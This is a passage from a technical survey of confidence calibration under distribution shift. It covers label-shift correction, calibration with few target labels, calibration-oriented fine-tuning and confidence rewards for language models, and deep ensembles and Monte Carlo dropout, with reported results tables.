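To keep the weights small, they also learn features that make source and target inputs hard to tell apart. They report that the full method calibrates better than existing methods under covariate shift. However, inputs with similar features can still have different labels, for example if the features discard a detail of a scan that affects the diagnosis.

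Label shift calls for a different correction. Because each class still looks the same, Bayes' rule gives

$$q(y\mid x) \propto p(y\mid x)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

In the earlier example, the share of patients with pneumonia rose from 10% to 30%. The correction therefore multiplies the probability of pneumonia by 3 and the probability of no pneumonia by 0.78. It then rescales the two results so that they add up to one, which changes a predicted 31% chance of pneumonia to 63%.

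The new class frequencies are usually unknown, but Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) showed how to estimate them from unlabelled inputs. Their method starts from the source frequencies, adjusts the model's probabilities on the target inputs, averages them to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies settle. The method relies on good source probabilities and a real label shift. If a new scanner blurred the images and the model predicted pneumonia less often as a result, the method would underestimate how common pneumonia is and lower its probability further.

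### The limit of calibration without target labels

Without an assumption about how source and target are related, no method can guarantee good calibration from unlabelled target data. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, by Afrin and Shihab, has a short proof. It uses two possible targets in which every input is the same and the model always gives the same answer with the same confidence. The answer is right with probability 1/4 in one target and 3/4 in the other. The source data are the same in both cases.

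A method without target labels sees identical data in the two cases, so it has to return the same corrected confidence $c$. Since

$$\left|c-\tfrac14\right|+\left|c-\tfrac34\right| \ge \tfrac12,$$

at least one of the two errors is 1/4 or more. Choosing $c = 0.5$ gives an error of exactly 1/4 in both. More unlabelled inputs would not help, because they would be the same in both cases too. With accuracies of 0 and 1 in place of 1/4 and 3/4, the same argument raises the unavoidable error to 1/2.

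This is a worst case, so some methods without target labels may still work on real shifts. Importance weighting avoids the worst case by assuming that labels depend on inputs in the same way as in the source, which rules out at least one of the two targets.

For language models, agreement between repeated answers is another substitute for labels. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (April 2026) uses just two answers to each unlabelled calibration question. Whether they agree is a noisy signal of the model's self-consistency, the probability that a fresh answer would match the one it gave. A single pair gives little information, but if the answers agree on 70 of 100 questions with similar confidence scores, average self-consistency on those questions is about 0.7. Isotonic regression then maps each confidence score to the rate of agreement,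 so the model has to answer only once at deployment.

The score can be the reasoning model's token probability, or a small model can learn a better one. The small model takes the reasoning model's internal state after an answer and predicts whether another answer would agree with it. The researchers tested both versions on nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They created shifts by fitting the correction on some languages or datasets and testing it on others. The table shows average ECE.

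| | New languages | New maths dataset | New question-answering dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities corrected by agreement | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Learned score corrected by agreement | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 answers to each new question | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The learned score improved on raw token probabilities in all three settings, but only slightly on new maths datasets. Sampling 100 answers to each new question worked better but took far more compute. Fitting the learned score requires no labels, so developers could refit it on questions from the target distribution, which would remove the mismatch between calibration and test questions.

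The gap between agreement and correctness would remain. Even with 100 answers per question, ECE on question answering was 0.141, so the gap can be substantial in practice.

### A few labels from the target

Target labels provide the missing information directly, but a small number of them gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. With $n$ labels, the standard error of a measured accuracy $a$ is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. If the true accuracy is 50%, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points with 16 labels and 5 points with 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

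More labels are needed when every class has to be reliable. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a set of possible labels instead of one answer with a confidence. For each class, the set must include the right label at a chosen rate. They prove that without target labels, a method that is safe under every possible shift must sometimes return needlessly large sets. If each of $K$ classes gets the same number of labels, the number needed per class grows in proportion to $\ln K/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error in each class's threshold. A hospital that wants reliable results for rare diseases may therefore need to label many more scans than one that cares only about the average.

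Afrin and Shihab tested how much just 16 labels can help. They used 13 language models as judges. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a small language model's answer, and rated the small model's answer for correctness from 0 to 1. The questions came from eight domains, including school maths, reading comprehension, summarization and programming, with 40 questions in each.

A transfer means fitting a correction on one domain and applying it to another. Eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters gave 448 primary transfers. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, added 56. The researchers then repeated the 448 primary transfers with answers from a different small model, which brought the total to 1,176. In each domain, they used 24 questions to fit corrections when the domain was the source and to test them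 when it was the target. They kept another 16 questions from which target labels could be drawn.

The table gives the results for the primary transfers. The average Brier score without correction was 0.414 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a negative change is an improvement.

| Correction | Data used for fitting | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
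| Platt scaling | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | One other domain and unlabelled target inputs | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with label-shift correction | One other domain and unlabelled target inputs | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | Seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% |

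Afrin and Shihab emphasize that temperature scaling with 16 target labels made 9% of transfers worse, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted on the source. These two setups differ in both method and data. Target labels cut the share of worsened transfers from 34% to 12% for Platt scaling, but only from 13% to 9% for temperature scaling, which could easily be due to chance. Fitting one temperature on seven other domains also improved the Brier score almost as much as using 16 target labels. For this kind of task, choosing temperature scaling over Platt scaling may matter about as much as having target labels.

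Platt scaling transfers poorly because its added constant depends on how accurate the answers were in the source domain. In about a fifth of the source fits, the slope fell almost to zero, so nearly every answer got the same confidence, close to the source accuracy. If only 20% of the source answers were right, such a fit would assign about 0.2 to every target answer, even if 70% of those were right. The constant helps when developers fit it on the target, as it did for the small models whose stated confidence was always too high.

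Importance weighting had almost no effect because the domains did not overlap. The researchers estimated the weights with a classifier based on the words in each question. It usually separated source from target perfectly, because domains such as maths problems and programming tasks share little wording. All the source questions then looked equally unlike the target, so after the researchers capped the largest weights and rescaled them, each weight was close to 1. Typically, the 24 weighted examples carried as much information as 23.9 equally weighted ones, so the weighted fit was almost the same as the ordinary one.

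To rule out a programming error, the researchers tested importance weighting on an artificial covariate shift in which the domains overlapped. It lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the true weights did. Its failure on the real domains therefore doesn't show that the method is wrong, or that the labels for a given input had changed. A classifier that compared the questions by meaning instead of wording might have found some overlap between the real domains. Label-shift correction lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214 on an artificial label shift, but it harmed calibration on the real domains because they differed in more than how often answers were right.

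Repeating the experiment with different answers supported the main result. Source-fitted Platt scaling made 24% of those transfers worse, compared with 5% for temperature scaling with 16 target labels. The stronger judges had better raw confidence, so a bad correction could do more harm. Among the judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, source-fitted Platt scaling made 55% of transfers worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, source-fitted Platt scaling raised the average Brier score by 0.052, while Platt scaling with 16 target labels lowered it by 0.052 and made none of the 56 transfers worse.

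The 1,176 transfers are weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests would be, because many of them share judges and domains. Each domain had only 40 questions, so individual results are noisy and some of the apparent harm may be due to chance. Twelve of the 13 judges had at most about 9 billion parameters, and both models that wrote the answers were even smaller. All the questions were in English, and imperfect automatic rules produced the labels for summarization and for questions about common misconceptions. Even the best correction left an average ECE of 0.254. Small test samples inflate that figure, but a developer with 16 target labels should still expect a large calibration error.

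## What does retraining for calibration achieve?

Retraining changes a model's weights, so it can correct wrong answers and help separate them from right ones. Post-hoc calibration cannot correct answers and does little to separate right from wrong. Retraining can mean training a model with a loss that discourages extreme confidence, fine-tuning a finished model to improve its calibration, or updating a model on labelled data from the target distribution.

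### Losses that discourage extreme confidence

Fine-tuning on a small dataset tends to cause overconfidence because, once the model gets every training example right, larger logits always lower the negative log-likelihood (NLL). Three well-known losses weaken this push toward larger logits.

Label smoothing softens the training labels. The true class $y$ gets a target of $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1, and the other $K-1$ classes share the remaining $\varepsilon$:

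$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\ln \hat{p}_y - \frac{\varepsilon}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq y}\ln \hat{p}_k.$$

Entropy regularisation keeps the ordinary label but adds a bonus for spreading the probabilities out, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} = -\ln \hat{p}_y - \lambda H(\hat{p}), \qquad H(\hat{p}) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat{p}_k \ln \hat{p}_k.$$

Focal loss shrinks the loss on examples that the model already gets right with high confidence:

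$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}} = -(1-\hat{p}_y)^{\gamma}\ln \hat{p}_y.$$

If the true class has a logit of 4 and the other two classes have logits of 2 and 1, doubling all three raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98 and lowers the ordinary cross-entropy loss. With label smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the same change raises the loss from 0.42 to 0.52. The smoothed loss is lowest when the probabilities equal the targets of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, so training does not favor a confidence above 0.9. Focal loss has no such cap, but with $\gamma = 2$, an example whose true class has a probability of 0.9 contributes only 1% of its ordinary loss, so more confidence can reduce the loss only slightly.

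These losses are biased on purpose. Suppose 80% of the training examples with certain features belong to one class and 20% to another. NLL is lowest at a confidence of 0.80, but label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is lowest at 0.74, and focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ at about 0.63. A model that fully minimized either of the last two losses would therefore be underconfident. The losses help when this bias roughly cancels the overconfidence from overfitting, but the two may not cancel on the target.

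Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested two of the losses in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*. They fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B with LoRA on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, then tested it on harder science questions (ARC-Challenge), a separate science set (SciQ) and questions about everyday situations (CommonsenseQA). The table shows expected calibration error (ECE).

| Training loss | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
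|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.065 | 0.183 | 0.067 | 0.254 |
| Label smoothing | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.050 | 0.218 |
| Focal loss | 0.043 | 0.163 | 0.055 | 0.195 |

Label smoothing removed about two fifths of the calibration error on ARC-Easy, and focal loss removed about a third. Both removed a smaller share on all three unfamiliar datasets, and label smoothing did not reduce the error on ARC-Challenge at all.

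### Anchoring a model to its early uncertainty

Xie and colleagues noticed that ECE is often lowest early in fine-tuning. On SciQ, for example, further training raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 93.0% to 93.4% but its ECE from 0.028 to 0.063. Their method, EUA-Cal, keeps a frozen copy of the early model and penalises the final model for moving too far from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \hat{p}_y + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{p}^{\,\text{early}} \,\|\, \hat{p}) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \hat{p}).$$

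Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first penalty uses the early model's predictions, and the second uses probabilities $q$ computed from its features. To compute $q$, the method averages the early model's features for each class and checks how similar an example is to each average. An example that lies between two classes gets a less certain $q$. On both ARC datasets, the best anchor was Llama3-8B before any fine-tuning, which fits the evidence that base models are usually well calibrated.

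EUA-Cal lowered ECE to 0.017 on ARC-Easy, 0.093 on ARC-Challenge, 0.025 on SciQ and 0.125 on CommonsenseQA. On the three unfamiliar datasets, its ECE was about half that of ordinary fine-tuning, or lower. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 79.8% to 77.6%. Of the twelve methods Xie and colleagues compared, EUA-Cal had the lowest ECE on every dataset except SciQ, where one other method was slightly better. The twelve did not include temperature scaling, so it is unclear how much of the gain a temperature fitted on ARC-Easy would have achieved.

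### Repairing calibration after preference training

Developers often start from a model that preference training has already made overconfident. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that such a model learns to favour one response strongly, and that it does the same on multiple-choice questions, including those it gets wrong. Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the model to predict the correct letter on 3,000 multiple-choice questions.

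Despite its name, the main version minimises ordinary NLL, without a calibration term, at a very low learning rate. Adding a calibration term made little difference. A second version also trains on the text of the questions, which raises accuracy but harms calibration. To limit the harm, it sorts the questions into bins by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin and adjusts the model's confidence towards that accuracy.

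The table shows the main version's ECE on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data, for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.101 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.082 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
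| Mistral-7B | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.112 | 0.042 |

Temperature scaling calibrated Llama as well as fine-tuning did and Vicuna better, but it was much worse on the other two models. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy on all four models, by 2 to 9 percentage points. The distribution shift was mild, though, because the training data also included school science questions.

Some of the same researchers proposed a successor in August 2026. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, start from the problem that a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another. Their method, CALM, gives each token $k$ in the vocabulary its own multiplier $d_k$ and offset $l_k$:

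$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{e^{d_k z_k + l_k}}{\sum_j e^{d_j z_j + l_j}}.$$

Temperature scaling is the special case in which every $d_k$ is $1/T$ and every $l_k$ is zero. CALM solves a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another. The inner problem fine-tunes the weights to minimise NLL on labelled examples. The outer problem chooses the multipliers and offsets that give the highest entropy on held-out inputs, provided that the weights stay optimal for the inner problem. Solving this exactly would take far too much compute, so at each update CALM trains a copy of the model for 20 short steps to estimate how far the weights are from the optimum. It then moves in a direction that raises entropy and reduces that gap.

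High entropy isn't the same as good calibration, and the outer problem uses no labels that could show when confidence has fallen far enough. The result therefore depends on the learning rates, which Jin and colleagues chose by comparing ECE.

They trained the same four models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, and tested them on multiple-choice questions. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

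| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | CALM | CALM, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 | 0.110 ± 0.085 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 | 0.040 ± 0.002 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 0.089 ± 0.002 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 | 0.149 ± 0.121 |

CALM did best on three models, and temperature scaling did best on OLMo-2. The results for Llama and Mistral varied too much between runs for a developer to rely on them, and Mistral's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. The ECE values listed for the chosen learning rates are identical to the reported test results. If the researchers chose the settings using the test questions, the table overstates CALM's performance.

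Temperature scaling was at a disadvantage here because the temperature was fitted on Alpaca. For Llama, the fitted temperature was 0.53, which raised the model's confidence, but the right temperature for the multiple-choice questions was 2.18, which would have lowered it. A developer who expected multiple-choice questions could have fitted the temperature on a separate set of them.

Jin and colleagues also tried entropy regularisation with a fixed weight, and concluded from its weaker results that no fixed weight can replace the nested method. But they tried only two weights, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$. Entropy over Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens cannot exceed 11.8, so even the larger weight changes the loss by at most about 0.0001. Training with either weight is therefore close to ordinary fine-tuning, and the results are weak evidence of how entropy regularisation would perform at a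 useful strength.

### Rewarding accurate stated confidence

A model that states its confidence as text needs a different kind of training. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers gives it no reason to state that confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore subtract a Brier score from the reward. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states a confidence $q$, the reward is

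$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2,$$

which is highest when $q = p$. It then equals $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

With a logarithmic penalty, training can favour deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. The Brier penalty prevents this because it never exceeds 1.

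The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often be unsure, then tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense. One baseline added a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right.

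| | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets | Accuracy, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 53.3% |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 53.9% |
| The same, with a second model | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 53.9% |
| Reward with Brier score | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 56.2% |

The gain in AUROC is the strongest argument for retraining, because rescaling cannot produce it. After ordinary reinforcement learning, stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied temperature scaling to confidence from this kind of training. On medical exam questions, the best temperature was about 48, which compressed stated confidences between 0.5 and 1 into the range from 0.50 to 0.62 and left selective prediction unchanged.

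The main comparison leaves out a stronger post-hoc baseline, which is temperature scaling applied to the answer's average token probability. On HotpotQA, this probability had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 of the new method's stated confidence. Its ECE was 0.36, but temperature scaling might have removed much of that error. On the other datasets, the token probability's AUROC fell to 0.60, so retraining would probably have kept its advantage there.

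Damani and colleagues also trained models on maths, and first briefly fine-tuned one version on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty. That version had the lowest ECE on unfamiliar datasets, 0.18, but its accuracy there was only 44%, compared with 51% without the fine-tuning.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. Before reasoning, the model can judge only the question, so the target for its confidence is the fraction of several attempts at that question that succeed. After answering, the target is whether that answer is right. If six of eight attempts succeed, the first target is 0.75 for all eight, while the second is 1 for the six right answers and 0 for the two wrong ones.

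They trained Cohere models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on maths problems with numerical answers. Their five other reinforcement-learning methods included Damani and colleagues' reward and simplified versions of three more. The table shows the ECE of the final stated confidence on three unfamiliar datasets: GPQA (hard science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (both factual questions).

| | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
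|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, reward for right answers only | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7B, best other method | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.464 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B, reward for right answers only | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30B, best other method | 0.090 | 0.119 | 0.374 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

To check that the pairing of targets mattered, Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets, and ECE rose in all six comparisons. But even with the right pairing, the models were badly overconfident on SimpleQA, where they answered only about 5% of questions correctly. Always stating a confidence of 5% would have given an ECE near zero. A few labelled SimpleQA questions would have revealed this, but the main results don't include temperature or Platt scaling, so they don't show how much such labels would improve calibration.

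### Updating the model on target data

Developers who have labels from the target distribution can use them to refit the post-hoc correction or to train the model further. Recalibration is enough if the model's answers are still good. If the right answers have changed, as in conditional shift, recalibration can only lower the model's confidence in its mistakes.

Suppose a model is right on 60% of target cases and gives each a confidence of 0.9. Its Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 1, is 0.33. Perfect recalibration lowers every confidence to 0.6 and the score to 0.24. If further training instead raises accuracy to 80% and leaves the confidence at 0.9, the score is 0.17, even though the model is still overconfident. Recalibrating the updated model improves the score only slightly, to 0.16.

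That example assumes there are enough labels to improve the model's answers. Sixteen labels can be enough to fit a useful temperature, but a large model fine-tuned on 16 examples may fit them perfectly and become more overconfident. With a larger set, developers can train on one part and fit a temperature on the rest. They need to keep the two parts separate because a model's confidence on its training examples doesn't reliably indicate its confidence on other examples.

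The closest comparisons come from the four models that preference training had made overconfident. In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues drew the training and test questions from the same multiple-choice collection, so the training labels serve as a substitute for target labels.

| Model | Temperature scaling: ECE, accuracy | Calibration-aware fine-tuning: ECE, accuracy | CALM: ECE, accuracy |
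|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.022, 66.8% | 0.241, 71.7% | 0.175, 68.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.029, 44.7% | 0.239, 56.4% | 0.038, 45.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.059, 59.7% | 0.237, 69.4% | 0.086, 62.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.056, 59.8% | 0.245, 67.2% | 0.253, 60.9% |

Temperature scaling gave better calibration than either kind of fine-tuning on every model, while fine-tuning gave better answers. The methods used different numbers of labels, and without a Brier score or NLL it is hard to tell which produced better probabilities overall. Fitting a temperature after fine-tuning might have combined the two gains.

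Xiao and colleagues had found the opposite on similar questions. In their test, calibration-aware fine-tuning had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on all four models, with 0.024 against 0.113 on Llama. One likely reason for the difference is that Jin and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times higher when they repeated the method. They also got a much lower ECE for temperature scaling on the same Llama model, 0.022. Set-up details seem to matter at least as much as the choice between retraining and recalibration.

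Recalibration alone can greatly reduce calibration error when the labels match the test data. Luo and colleagues fitted a temperature to three post-trained models on labelled MMLU questions. ECE fell from between 0.108 and 0.238 to 0.015 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.023 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.052 for Gemma-3-27B. Their own method, which chooses the temperature without labels by comparing each model with its base version, reached 0.029, 0.024 and 0.052, respectively.

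### What retraining requires

Retraining a model requires access to its weights, or at least a provider that offers fine-tuning. Using a special loss or reward also requires control over the training code. Temperature scaling needs only logits or a stated confidence, so it can be used with many closed models.

Retraining usually needs more labels as well. The methods above used between about 2,000 and 48,000 labeled training examples, and reinforcement learning needs questions whose answers a program or another model can check.

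The compute required varies widely by method. For a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters on one A100 graphics processor, Jin and colleagues report less than a minute for temperature scaling, about 10 minutes for label smoothing and about two hours for CALM. Reinforcement learning must generate several answers to each question at every training step. *EpiCaR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, adds that training with confidence rewards is often unstable and sensitive to its settings. The trained model can also need more compute to answer questions. In Damani and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar datasets, the model averaged 300 tokens per answer, compared with 142 after ordinary reinforcement learning, because it also reasoned about its uncertainty.

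The larger burden may be testing the model again, because new weights can change any answer. After CALM training on Alpaca, Llama's average accuracy on five general language benchmarks fell by 5.8 percentage points, while Vicuna's and OLMo-2's barely changed. An adaptive form of label smoothing, trained on the multiple-choice questions, lowered accuracy by about 14 points for all four models. When Xiao and colleagues checked whether their fine-tuning had made responses less helpful, GPT-4 preferred the new responses in 46% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. Such tests don't measure whether a model still refuses dangerous requests, so developers would have to repeat their safety tests too. Temperature scaling applied only to the reported confidence leaves the answers unchanged, so developers mainly need to check which cases now pass the threshold for acting without review.

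## What do deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout add, and at what cost?

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout average several predictions for each input, whereas a temperature-scaled or retrained model makes only one. Where the predictions disagree, the average is less confident, so these methods can lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs without labels from the target distribution. However, they take several times as much computation, and the averaged confidence can still be badly calibrated.

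### How the two methods work

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several separately trained models. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, give a simple recipe. Developers start $M$ networks from different random weights, train each on the whole training set in a different random order, and average their outputs:

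$$\bar{p}_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat{p}_{m,k}(x).$$

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" (Lakshminarayanan et al., 2017) recommends five networks by default. It also reports that training each network on a bootstrap resample of the data, to make the networks differ more, gave worse results. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each network has less to learn from.

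Monte Carlo dropout gets its predictions from a single model. Dropout reduces overfitting by switching off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015). They run each input through the network $T$ times, with different units switched off each time, and average the outputs.

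Suppose a two-class model classifies two scans, each with confidence 0.9. Any fixed temperature would still give both scans the same confidence, but averaging the model with others in an ensemble can give them different ones. If two other models also give the first scan's predicted class 0.9, the average stays at 0.9. If they give the second scan's predicted class 0.3 and 0.6, the average falls to 0.6. Averaging can therefore improve how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, which temperature scaling barely does.

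### Uncertainty within and between members

An average of 0.6 can also arise when all three models give the class exactly 0.6. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, separate the two cases with entropy, which is larger when the probabilities are more spread out:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(\hat{p}_m) + \text{disagreement}.$$

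If three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, their average is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.673 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). The entropies of the individual predictions are 0.325, 0.611 and 0.673, with a mean of 0.536. The remaining 0.137 comes from disagreement between the models. If all three models give 0.6, the total is still 0.673, but none of it comes from disagreement.

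The entropy of each member's predictions is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between members is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. This split is imperfect. Balabanov and Linander note that a language model may be unsure of the square root of 123,456,789 because of limits in its architecture. The split would then count that uncertainty as aleatoric, even though the question has a definite answer.

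Ensemble members can also agree on a wrong answer, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Under conditional shift, for example, where the correct answer for a given input changes, every member will probably still give the old one.

### Why calibrated members can form a miscalibrated ensemble

An ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average:

$$\max_k \bar{p}_k \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k \hat{p}_{m,k}.$$

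In the example, the member that gives the first class 0.3 gives the other class 0.7. The members' confidences in their own answers are therefore 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, which average 0.73, while the ensemble's confidence is 0.6. This drop helps if the members are overconfident, but it may be too large or too small.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, prove that calibrated members can make things worse. Suppose that mean confidence equals accuracy for every member and for the ensemble. Then

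$$\text{ensemble accuracy} = \text{ensemble confidence} \le \text{mean member confidence} = \text{mean member accuracy}.$$

If an ensemble and its members were all calibrated, the ensemble would be no more accurate than its average member. Ensembles usually are more accurate, so an ensemble of calibrated members is normally underconfident.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measured this effect with ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100:

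| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual models | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Their ensemble | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Individual models after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the temperature-scaled models | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble with temperature scaling after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

Averaging the overconfident models improved calibration, but averaging the calibrated ones made expected calibration error (ECE) about six times larger. The ensemble of calibrated models still had a much better negative log-likelihood (NLL) than its members because its answers were more accurate.

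For two-class problems, Rahaman and Thiery also show that the loss of confidence grows with the squared differences between members' probabilities. The disagreement that makes an ensemble useful can therefore also make it underconfident. They found the same problem with Monte Carlo dropout. On CIFAR-100, averaging dropout passes raised ECE from 0.049 to about 0.09 for networks trained on blends of two images, which tends to cause underconfidence. Seligmann and colleagues similarly found that, on shifted data, ensembles were usually less confident than single models but not necessarily better calibrated.

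The remedy is to average the predicted probabilities first and then fit a temperature $T$ to the average, so that the final probabilities are proportional to $\bar{p}_k^{1/T}$. With two classes and $T = 0.5$, an average of 0.6 rises to 0.69. The best temperature was below 1 in all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, so the scaling always raised confidence.

They also tried applying one temperature to all the members before averaging, but chose the value that gave the best averaged predictions. This worked about as well, and left the members slightly overconfident. The important step is therefore to fit the temperature to the ensemble's output instead of calibrating each member separately. This argument assumes no distribution shift. Under shift, the lower confidence that results from calibrating members first could offset some overconfidence.

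### Is Monte Carlo dropout really Bayesian?

Gal and Ghahramani offer a theoretical reason to take the spread of dropout predictions seriously. In Bayesian terms, the posterior is the probability distribution over a model's weights given the training data and a prior, which describes the plausible weights before training. Computing it exactly is infeasible for a large network. Variational inference instead takes a simpler family of distributions and looks for the one, $q$, that is closest to the posterior. It does so by minimising

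$$-\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\bigl[\ln p(\text{data} \mid w)\bigr] + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \text{prior}).$$

The first term favours weights that fit the data, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior. With dropout, $q$ is the distribution over weights produced by randomly switching off units in one trained network. Gal and Ghahramani show that ordinary dropout training with weight decay approximately minimises this objective for a deep Gaussian process. Each dropout pass uses weights drawn from $q$, so averaging the predictions from several passes approximates a Bayesian model average.

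The main objection is that $q$ can be a poor substitute for the posterior, which should usually narrow as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that copying every training example any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged if the dropout rate and weight penalty stay the same. They concede that the case is somewhat contrived, but it shows that the method gives the same distribution for a thousand identical observations as for one.

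Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, work out the spread for a very simple network. It adds up $K$ weights, drops each with probability $r$, and learns to predict a number whose average in the training data is $\bar{y}$. After training, the variance of its predictions is

$$\frac{K r(1-r)\,\bar{y}^2}{\bigl(K(1-r)+r\bigr)^2}.$$

In this formula, the variance does not depend on the number of training examples. With 500 weights and an average of 10, it is 0.05 at a dropout rate of 20% and 0.20 at 50%. It also grows with the size of the predicted number, which is unrelated to how much the network has learned. Verdoja and Kyrki saw similar behaviour in a network with several layers, though it was still small and predicted numbers instead of classes.

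*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) also criticizes the shape of the distribution. With two units that can each be on or off, dropout produces four weight settings, so the distribution always has several peaks, even when the true posterior has only one.

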